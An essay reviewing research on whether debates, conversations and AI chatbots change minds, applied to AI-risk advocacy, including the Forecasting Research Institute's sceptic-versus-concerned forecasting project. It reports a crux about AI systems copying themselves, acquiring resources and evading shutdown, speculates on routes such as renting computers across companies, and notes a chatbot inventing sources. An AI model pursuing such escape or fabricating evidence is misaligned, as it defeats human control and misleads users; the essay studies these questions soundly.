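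Le Pennec and Pons also found that voters hardly changed their policy preferences during campaigns but did change which issues they considered most important. They think news coverage, campaign activists and conversations with family, friends and coworkers probably influence votes more than debates do. A debate could still influence votes indirectly by giving those people something to talk about, but any such effect was too small or too slow to show up within a few days.

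### Reasons to hold debates anyway

Many people still debate AI in public. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, has made a standing offer to debate. Tegmark argued for a ban on superintelligence against the policy analyst Dean Ball on Doom Debates, a podcast devoted to such arguments (*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, 2025). The podcast's host, Liron Shapira, took on a series of challengers at a conference in Berkeley in June 2026. The audience voted only on when to bring in the next challenger, according to Shapira's *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (2026).

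In March 2026, the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus held a debate between two pairs of speakers on whether AI will enhance or diminish the human experience. Before it began, about 40% of the audience chose "enhance", 18% chose "diminish" and nearly half were uncertain. Asked to describe their feelings about AI in one word, people most often answered "scary". These answers suggest that many people find AI frightening without having decided that it is bad for them. UBC Okanagan News' *Debaters, audience test AI's influence on the human experience* (2026) does not report a closing vote.

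The case for holding debates depends mostly on benefits that an audience vote doesn't measure. A debate makes speakers commit to claims that others can check. According to a commenter on von Wendt's post, LeCun predicted at the Munk Debate that large language models would soon be obsolete. That had not happened by 2026. A debate also includes an opponent who can point out the weakest part of an argument. A speaker alone can leave that part out, and an audience new to the subject may not notice.

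Recruitment is another reason to hold debates. A debate that doesn't change the audience's vote may still be worthwhile if one listener in a thousand goes on to work on AI safety or advise a minister. This is plausible but hard to test, and the same debate could equally inspire someone to join an AI company.

Debates also show the public that experts disagree. In 2023 a person who thought of AI catastrophe as science fiction would have learned that Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field, took it seriously, while someone already worried would have learned that LeCun did not. Learning this can move both people towards the middle, which helps campaigners only where most people start out dismissive. Debates also make the danger a respectable subject for argument, though that may have mattered more in 2023 than it does now that heads of AI companies talk about it.

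Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Intelligence Squared's American series, told Drutman that people often said they had voted the same way before and after a debate but were surprised to find the other side's arguments intellectually respectable. This is an organiser's impression of people who stayed afterwards to talk, but it is consistent with what Schwardmann and colleagues found in debaters, who learned more of the opposing case without becoming less attached to their own.

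Drutman thinks balanced argument is most valuable where decisions are made. Lawmakers and their staff often know little about technical subjects and rely on whoever comes to see them. Corporations spend $34 on lobbying for every $1 spent by public interest groups and unions. A debate before a legislative committee would reach fewer people than one in a concert hall, but more of them would have some power over the outcome. Unlike audience members voting anonymously in an auditorium, they would also have to answer to party leaders and donors.

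Organisers could learn much more with little extra effort by asking audience members for probabilities, publishing the number who moved in each direction, and emailing the same people again a month later. The Munk Debate's organisers already had the email addresses.

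## Whether discussion changes minds better than debate

Someone who wants to change an AI company chief executive's mind can challenge them to a debate or ask for a conversation. Conjecture prefers debates, arguing that they spread truth by testing ideas and filtering out weaker arguments. A commenter responding to Conjecture called this "extremely not true", because lots of things sound good in a debate but fail under careful analysis. The commenter would rather have experts talk in private and publish a summary afterwards.

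One argument for discussion over debate is that people can more easily admit what they don't know in private. Suppose a campaigner asks an AI executive how the company would correct a superintelligence that resisted correction, and the executive doesn't know. On stage, the executive has to answer anyway, and most listeners can't check the answer, so they may judge it by how confident the executive sounds. In a private conversation, the executive could admit not knowing, ask what the campaigner would do, and come back a week later with a different view.

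People resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image, according to research reviewed in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019). Giving way means admitting that they were wrong, and it can make them feel manipulated. Both problems remain without an audience, so a campaigner who privately accuses an executive of endangering everyone may get no further than they would on stage.

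Debate also has the advantage that it can be productive even between adversaries. *In defense of debate*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, points out that a debate only has to resolve one specific contradiction, so it takes less collaboration and less shared terminology. An executive who thinks the campaigner is a crank might accept a challenge to debate but is unlikely to offer an open-minded conversation.

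### Lazy advocates and demanding listeners

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a more general reason to expect people to think better together. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that reasoning evolved for arguing with others rather than for thinking alone. When people produce arguments, they are biased and lazy. They look for reasons on their own side and stop at the first one that seems good enough. They are more demanding when they judge other people's arguments, because accepting bad ones would leave them worse off.

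In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to show that people judge arguments more critically when they think someone else made them. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. They then evaluated answers and explanations presented as other people's, but one of these was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument.

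If people are better at judging arguments than at making them, groups should do better than individuals when members can criticise each other. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), students had to work out which cards to turn over to test a logical rule. Only 9% of those who worked alone got it right, compared with 75% of the groups. But anyone can check the answer to a puzzle like this once somebody has explained it. Nobody can yet check whether superintelligence would escape human control, so groups discussing that question can't expect the same improvement.

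The theory also favours discussion over debate less clearly than it might seem. Debates supply opponents who attack weak reasons, which helps correct lazy reasoning. But neither speaker is a good listener, since each is busy preparing a reply and has nothing to gain from being convinced, so the judging is left to the audience. *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"*, an essay about how people argue, describes debate as two biased searches pitted against each other, mostly for the benefit of undecided third parties. The Argument's *Who is arguing for?* similarly defends public argument as something for the "silent audience". The theory therefore suggests using debates to persuade listeners and discussions to persuade the other speaker.

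### The same argument as a debate and as a discussion

Most experiments on political conversation compare talking with not talking, so they don't show whether the format matters. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared discussion with debate directly. The 527 participants were American Republicans and Democrats recruited online. Of these, 469 argued in writing with an AI chatbot about a political issue, such as postal voting or oil and gas drilling, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, played an outspoken acquaintance at a party. It opened with a provocative remark, and the participant had to take the opposite side. The median exchange lasted about 16 minutes.

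The researchers randomly varied whether participants had a debate or a discussion with the chatbot. In a debate, the chatbot used phrases like "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. In a discussion, it used phrases like "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground, without necessarily compromising. The researchers also randomly varied whether participants defended their own view or argued against it, with the chatbot taking the opposite side.

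The main outcome was the gap between how favourably people rated their own side's supporters and the other side's. Among participants who argued against their own view, discussion narrowed this gap more than debate did (d = 0.26), so the average person in a discussion saw a greater reduction than about 60% of the people in debates. Among participants who defended their own view, the gap narrowed by 0.27 standard deviations after discussions and 0.34 after debates, which was not a significant difference.

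An AI executive would be defending their own view, as would almost anyone else who argues about AI in earnest. For such people, the experiment gives no reason to prefer discussion. The advantage it found is more relevant to a classroom or a workshop, where people may agree to play devil's advocate. Even there, the result calls for some caution. Zhu and colleagues had predicted it, but they tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and 17% of the people who were supposed to argue against their own view didn't.

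Most of the outcomes were feelings and attitudes towards opponents, such as warmth, empathy and tolerance. Somebody can come to like people who fear AI without becoming more afraid of it. The researchers also measured opinions on the issue itself. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who wrote an essay defending their own view (d = 0.43). They also moved further than people who argued against their own view with the chatbot (d = 0.20), so hearing a good opposing case seems to have changed minds more than having to make one.

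The change was narrow, however, and opinions on three other issues stayed the same. When 350 of the participants returned two weeks later to argue about a new topic, those who had defended their own view no longer felt warmer towards their opponents than they had at the start.

The experiment also left out most of what is supposed to make debate unhelpful. The participants had no audience and no reputation to protect, and they argued with a machine rather than a person who might enjoy beating them. The results suggest that without those pressures, a friendlier manner makes little difference to people who defend their own view, but the pressures themselves could still matter a great deal.

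### Debates between people

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, asked 203 participants, mostly students, for their views on divisive issues such as abortion law. The participants then spent 25 minutes preparing arguments, either for their own side or for the opposite one. In the debate sessions they argued with a partner in an anonymous text chat, and in the writing sessions they only wrote a statement. To win the full prize, a participant had to convince judges both that they had the better argument and that they really believed it.

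People who argued for the opposite side moved towards it, and the shift was still detectable about two weeks later, whether they had argued in a debate or in writing. They also came to dislike people on that side less. Writing reduced their dislike more at first, but the effect had faded by the follow-up, while the effect of debating lasted. This suggests that debates don't always harden people.

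But the comparison between debating and writing is weak. The researchers did not randomly assign people to debate or write. They ran the debates in late 2023 and early 2024, and the writing sessions in late 2024, shortly after a presidential election. Only 50 people took part in the writing sessions, compared with 153 in the debates, so a lasting effect of writing would have been harder to detect.

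It is also unclear whether these exchanges count as debates. Participants still competed, but the setup removed much of what makes losing unpleasant. The researchers told them to "maintain a conversational tone", because in trial runs people wrote more and felt less confused that way. Anonymity protected their reputations, and everyone knew that a participant might be pretending.

Such exercises may be hard to use widely. Only about 20–36% of participants, depending on the group, said they would do the activity again without being paid, and company heads and politicians would presumably be harder to recruit than students.

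### Conversations on the doorstep

Political canvassers have tried to reduce prejudice through conversations that are close to the opposite of a debate. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, a 2016 experiment in South Florida, Broockman and Kalla found that a single doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers asked voters about times when others had judged them for being different, and told them stories about transgender people. It was unclear which part of the conversation reduced prejudice.

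Kalla and Broockman then tested the effect of exchanging stories. Before the 2018 American elections, canvassers in Tennessee and California reached 2,374 voters. In the full version of the conversation, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion on unauthorised immigrants, listened without criticising it, told a story about an immigrant, and asked about a time when somebody had shown the voter compassion. The canvasser then corrected common misconceptions and argued for policies that would help immigrants. A second group of voters heard the same corrections and arguments without the exchange of stories, and a third had a one-minute conversation about something else.

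| Conversation | Average length | Effect compared with the unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, listening and arguments | 11 minutes | d = 0.08, lasting at least four months |
| Arguments only | 5 minutes | d = 0.02, which could be chance |

An effect of 0.08 is well below what researchers usually call small. It puts the average voter in the full group ahead of about 53% of those who had the unrelated conversation. On average, voters strongly supported 33% of the policies in the survey after the full conversation, compared with 29% after the unrelated one. These figures include people who opened the door but refused to talk. Among those who talked long enough to give an opinion, the effect was about 0.12. The result is impressive because few interventions still have an effect after four months, but a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to make use of it.

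The full conversation was also more than twice as long. Kalla and Broockman doubt that length explains its success, because longer conversations did no better in a second experiment, about transgender people. In that experiment, playing a video of somebody else's story worked as well as also having the voter and canvasser tell their own. In a third experiment, which used phone calls, the effect was half as large (d = 0.04).

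A persuasive story can change people's minds even without nonjudgmental listening, according to a field experiment reported in *Listen for a change?* Trained canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans, again about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and, independently, whether they listened attentively and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the change lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the matter more carefully, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

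So the evidence that withholding judgment helps persuade people is weaker than the first experiment suggests. Listening may still help in ways this experiment couldn't show, because its participants had already agreed to talk. Outside the experiment, a voter who dislikes the canvasser can close the door, and an executive who feels attacked can decline the next meeting.

AI campaigners would also struggle to use personal stories the way a canvasser does when describing an immigrant they know, because nobody knows a victim of superintelligence. Sympathy may also affect attitudes to a group of people but not estimates of a technical risk.

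### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which gives discussion much more time. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants, who are not asked to reach agreement, then talk in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the same survey again.

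In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, including immigration and health care. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a group who answered the same questions without attending. The participants moved towards each other on the most divisive policies and came to feel considerably warmer towards the other party. These changes were larger than any that canvassers or chatbots have produced in ten minutes. But a deliberative poll combines information, expert answers, moderated conversation and several days away from ordinary life, so the changes can't be attributed to the conversation alone. The expert sessions also include something very like a debate.

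In 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta used the method with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who considered how chatbots should behave, for example whether they should remember earlier conversations. This is a narrower question than whether anyone should build superintelligence. A deliberative poll on that broader question would be useful because it could show what ordinary people think after hearing both sides properly. It would not by itself persuade the developers, who don't attend as participants.

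### Tailored arguments from a machine

Dialogue can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which used to be a standard example of beliefs that evidence can't shift. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

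One possible explanation was that people find it easier to admit doubt to a chatbot, which has no political party and won't gloat. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject. All of them talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. In the expert group, 45% later wrote about their partner in words that clearly implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI.

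The label made no detectable difference. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Some of that fall might have happened without a conversation, because the researchers only included people who were at least 50% confident at the start, and extreme answers tend to moderate when people are asked again. This doesn't affect the comparison between the labels. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded people, and that a human expert who could produce the same facts on the spot would be equally persuasive.

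The AI in these conversations had a fixed position and instructions to reduce the participant's confidence, so they were not discussions in the sense of a shared search for the answer. They differed from a debate mainly in that the participant had no case to win and no audience. The AI also had the easier side of the question, because experts broadly agree that these beliefs are wrong. Experts don't agree about existential risk from AI, so a campaigner can't expect to win with facts in the same way. But many people's doubts rest partly on factual mistakes, such as the belief that no serious scientist is worried, and a conversation could correct those.

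Debate can change minds too, at least when one of the debaters is very good at it. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 online debates of about ten minutes each, with 900 participants. They assigned sides at random on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

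GPT-4 with this information was the most persuasive opponent. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the other side were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without it. Odds are hard to picture, but they convert into a simpler figure. If neither opponent is equally persuasive, the machine wins the comparison with probability

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%

Without the personal information, GPT-4 was not measurably more persuasive than a human. Humans were no more persuasive with the information than without it, so it only helped a speaker who could use it well. On topics where people held strong opinions, even GPT-4's advantage with the information could have been due to chance.

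In every other condition, participants tended to move towards the side they had to argue rather than the side they heard. Competition debaters persuade themselves in the same way, but these participants did so even though they were anonymous and had no audience. An ordinary debate between two people therefore pushed them apart, while a debate against a well-informed machine did not. People who defended their own view against Zhu and colleagues' chatbot also moved towards the chatbot's position. Together, the experiments suggest that the quality of the opposing case and its fit to the listener can outweigh the effect of arguing. Neither experiment tested a human opponent of comparable skill.

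### A chatbot about AI risk

Some campaigners already use this approach. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025), Mikhail Samin introduced a chatbot that argues AI is likely to kill everyone. "X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing somebody of an existential risk. Samin had talked to people ranging from Uber drivers to MPs' staff and found that their questions usually revealed which piece of information they were missing. The chatbot is supposed to find and supply that piece.

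After a reply, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". When Samin wrote the post, the 24 ratings had a median of 5 out of 10 and an average of 4.46. One of the zeros came from someone who was already convinced.

These ratings are very weak evidence about persuasion. The scale mixes two questions, so a 5 might mean that the answer was fairly helpful but changed nothing. Nobody recorded what people believed beforehand or checked again later. People who bother to rate a reply are probably unusual, which was Samin's own main worry. Samin was also suspicious of the positive ratings from AI safety researchers, who presumably needed no convincing.

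A commenter on the post's LessWrong version suggested a better test: asking roughly 300 people, before and after the conversation, to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. That would at least measure a change, although people who have just spent ten minutes reading about AI are likely to think of AI. A comparison group who talked to the chatbot about another danger would help account for this effect.

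The chatbot also argues more than it discusses. One user told it that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded and should stop, but it kept trying to convince the user that all six were loaded. Another commenter said the site seemed so set on convincing visitors that it put them on their guard, and recommended asking people about their own beliefs first. Samin thought pretending to care about visitors' opinions would be misleading.

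### Persuasion that works for false claims too

A commenter on Samin's post asked whether the same method could persuade people of the dangers of vaccines. Samin answered that the chatbot relied on valid arguments, but admitted that somebody could change its instructions to make it argue for anything, so he kept them private. Another user had found that the chatbot cited a survey figure that did not exist and gave links that led nowhere. Samin acknowledged that it invented links but said that such questions rarely came up.

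Some evidence supports this worry. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as claims about how well cloth masks work. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right only about half the time, and replied to questions. In other sessions, two AI systems debated opposite sides, and the person could question both.

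| Help from AI | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two systems | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser with an assigned side | 61.4% | 60.0% |

When the single adviser was right and the person was wrong, the person switched to the right answer in about 75% of sessions. But when the adviser was wrong and the person was right, the person abandoned the right answer in about half of sessions. The debate protected people better because an opponent was there to point out the error.

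This is a good argument for debate, but not against discussion. The adviser had to defend its side whether or not it was true, which a partner in an honest discussion would not do. The 68 people were also an audience and had no side to defend on stage. Among those sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, the advantage of debate was small enough to be due to chance.

More persuasive AI systems may make the problem worse. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes research in which arguments packed with information were the most convincing, but the most persuasive ones tended to be the least accurate. A campaign that measures only how many minds its chatbot changes could therefore reward inaccuracy, and its opponents could build a chatbot equally good at persuading people to dismiss the danger.

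### Private talks between people who already disagree

None of these experiments randomly varied whether an audience was present. It is plausible that people concede more in private, and research on consistency supports this, but direct evidence is missing. Privacy also isn't enough on its own, since the anonymous debaters still drifted towards their assigned side. There is better evidence for tailoring arguments to the listener, at least when the person doing it has good answers. A campaigner who gets an hour with an executive would probably gain more from finding out why the executive is confident and preparing a reply than from calling the meeting a discussion.

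The hardest case is a conversation between two well-informed people who have held opposite views for years. *Hashing out long standing disagreements seems low value*, an essay by an AI safety researcher with views close to those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a discouraging account of such conversations. In 2014, the researcher had hoped that people could settle these disagreements by staying in a room until they agreed. Over the following years, the researcher spent very roughly 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Paul Christiano, a more optimistic researcher, and about 100 more with four people at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work.

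The conversations had most of what advocates of discussion recommend. The participants respected each other, knew each other's arguments well and often had no audience. They tried plain arguing, discussion with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debate. None of these formats noticeably sped up agreement. The author still thought small shifts were possible and might add up, but stopped treating agreement as a realistic goal. People sometimes said the author's writing had convinced them, but they were usually bystanders the author had not been trying to reach.

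This is one participant's recollection, and the author calls the hours given low-confidence guesses. People who are sure they are right may also notice an opponent's failure to change their mind more readily than their own. The people who disagreed all took AI risk seriously, so the recollection is weak evidence of how an executive who has never heard the full case would respond. Nobody recorded the participants' probabilities before and after, whereas the organisers of a later eight-week exchange between AI experts and forecasters did.

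## What happened when experts and forecasters argued about AI risk for eight weeks

Twenty-two people who disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed. Half were sceptics and half were concerned. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

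The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what would settle it. The project is the most careful attempt so far to test whether well-informed people can change each other's minds about AI risk by arguing.

### The tournament that exposed the gap

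The institute had found the disagreement a year earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, experts on AI and other dangers made forecasts alongside superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about every danger in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI.

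The tournament rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, yet neither group persuaded the other much. Critics thought it was a poor test. The writer Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant noticed that people commented less as the tournament went on. Another saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

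### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The researchers ran a second project in April and May 2023 to try to fix these problems. They picked 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) from the tournament who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The researchers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

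The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading and three question sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. The exchange was a discussion rather than a debate, since nobody could win, and most of it took place on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when people became combative.

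The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than the usual meaning of existential risk. If AI took permanent control of the world but left billions of people alive and the economy running, that would not count.

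### How far they moved

| | Median at start | Median at end | Average at start | Average at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose while their average fell, so it is hard to say that they moved in either direction as a group. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a forecast only to correct a typing error.

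Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but most of their reasons had little to do with the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they were less worried because governments and the public were starting to react. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures had signed a public statement about the danger. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, which the definition left out, and the sixth gave no reason.

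So the largest identifiable influence on the concerned group was news that other people were taking the danger seriously. That makes sense, since people who warn of a danger should be less afraid once others heed the warning. But it means the fall from 25% to 20% is poor evidence that the sceptics' arguments worked.

### How much evidence it would take

Bayes's rule gives a way to measure the distance between the groups. It says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is simplest when written with odds:

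odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 0.1% is the same as odds of 1 to 999, and 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. To get from the first to the second, a sceptic needs a likelihood ratio of

(1/3) ÷ (1/999) = 333

In other words, the median sceptic would have to see evidence 333 times more likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. Eight or nine independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the danger is real, would be about enough. The sceptics actually moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2.

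The concerned group lowered its odds of a catastrophe from 1:3 to 1:4, or from 25% to 20%. This is how far they would have moved if they had seen evidence that is 1.33 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. In percentage points, they seem to have moved 250 times as far as the sceptics, but both groups barely moved when measured by the strength of evidence needed to justify their changes.

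The rule also shows why a good argument can do little to change a sceptic's mind. Someone who thinks clever people can make a plausible case for nearly any disaster will expect to hear one about AI whether or not the danger is real, so for them, hearing it has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first, which critics of the tournament had proposed, was that the two groups may not have engaged with each other enough, or may not have understood each other's arguments.

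At the end of the project, participants listed the three arguments they thought were strongest on each side. The two groups' lists largely matched. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for the danger rests on theory. Concerned participants attributed much the same points to them. Sceptics could likewise give the concerned group's arguments that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably share human aims, and that competition pushes companies to be careless.

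This is evidence that the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. The researchers call the evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because a person can summarise an argument correctly without having thought through why others find it convincing. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

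### Questions that would change their minds

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger one. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline around 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if that event happened.

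The report gives an example of a fairly good crux for someone who starts at 25%. This person thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to what the person believes now:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If a person's possible future estimates averaged 20% and their current estimate was higher, they would already expect to become less worried and should lower their estimate today. For the same reason, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever rising to 1%. People with very low estimates must therefore consider almost any single question unlikely to change their estimate much.

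A crux is valuable if its answer could change someone's view a lot and the surprising answer is reasonably likely. The researchers compared each question with a perfect oracle that could reveal whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For at least half the people in each group, the question most valuable to them was worth 5–10% as much as the oracle.

Some popular questions made no difference to the median participant's estimate of catastrophe in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the American government would require testing of AI systems before their release. An enforced international pause of at least six months mattered more. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 9% if one happened by 2030, but gave it only a 5% chance. The median sceptic gave it a 3% chance and would hardly change their estimate if it happened.

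Leaving aside one question about economic growth by 2070, each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants' estimate of the risk would fall to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, said that their own estimates had halved. The same news would not change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics' estimate would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put the risk at 5% or more. Participants probably assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only for a good reason, and didn't assume this about people on the other side.

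### The best shared crux

The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether, by 31 December 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that the best AI systems can do three things on their own outside the laboratory: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

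Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining their two forecasts gives about a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities. With that weighting, the expected gap shrinks by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

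The table also shows that if testers find the abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react, leaving them further apart. Only a "no" would bring them closer, by reassuring Yael. A "no" has to wait for the deadline, so the crux can't yet have brought them closer in 2026. Other sceptics would react more strongly to a "yes" than Blake. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

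People may still dispute the answer in 2030, because a system might avoid being switched off by renting computers from several companies and keeping a copy on each, or it might have to break into well-guarded data centres, which is far harder. Some concerned participants also said a positive finding would reassure them, because it would mean the tests had caught the problem in time.

There is good reason to doubt that people can predict their own reactions. When concerned participants spent ten minutes estimating how likely a catastrophe would be after two escalating disasters caused by AI, their median answer was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, which was lower than their initial estimate. They also mostly expected new policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because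 of how governments and the public were responding.

### How the early forecasts fared

Some of the forecasts can now be checked, and AI has advanced faster than either group expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, while the experts predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up showing that both groups had badly underestimated progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred.

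The 2023 project had a harder mathematical question, about whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems or one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the concerned group did not expect more from AI in every area.

The missed forecasts on the Olympiad and the benchmarks weaken the sceptics' general argument that new technology takes longer than enthusiasts expect. They do much less to settle the argument about catastrophe, because in 2023 both sides expected that even a solution to one of the famous problems would barely change their estimates. The median sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% with a solution and 0.10% without one, and the median concerned participant said they would be slightly less worried if one were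 found.

It is also unclear whether a good forecasting record makes anyone more accurate about the year 2100. Superforecasters mostly earned their reputation on political questions that resolved within two years. The experts came closer on the Olympiad, but accurately predicting how fast AI improves doesn't guarantee accuracy about whether it will kill everyone.

### Agreement over a thousand years

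The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the distant future, fits the evidence better. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

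At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

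Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. Overall, the concerned group put the chance of something terrible at about 40%, and the sceptics put it at about 30%. Those figures are remarkably close for groups whose estimates of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the agreement comes from grouping different fears together. The sceptics saw a 4% chance that people would misuse AI and make life miserable by 2100, compared with 2% in the concerned group. They also expected more obstacles to AI dominance. They thought robots would lag behind software, some important tasks would still need humans, and society might choose not to use a powerful system widely. The median sceptic gave that last possibility a 20.4% chance, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

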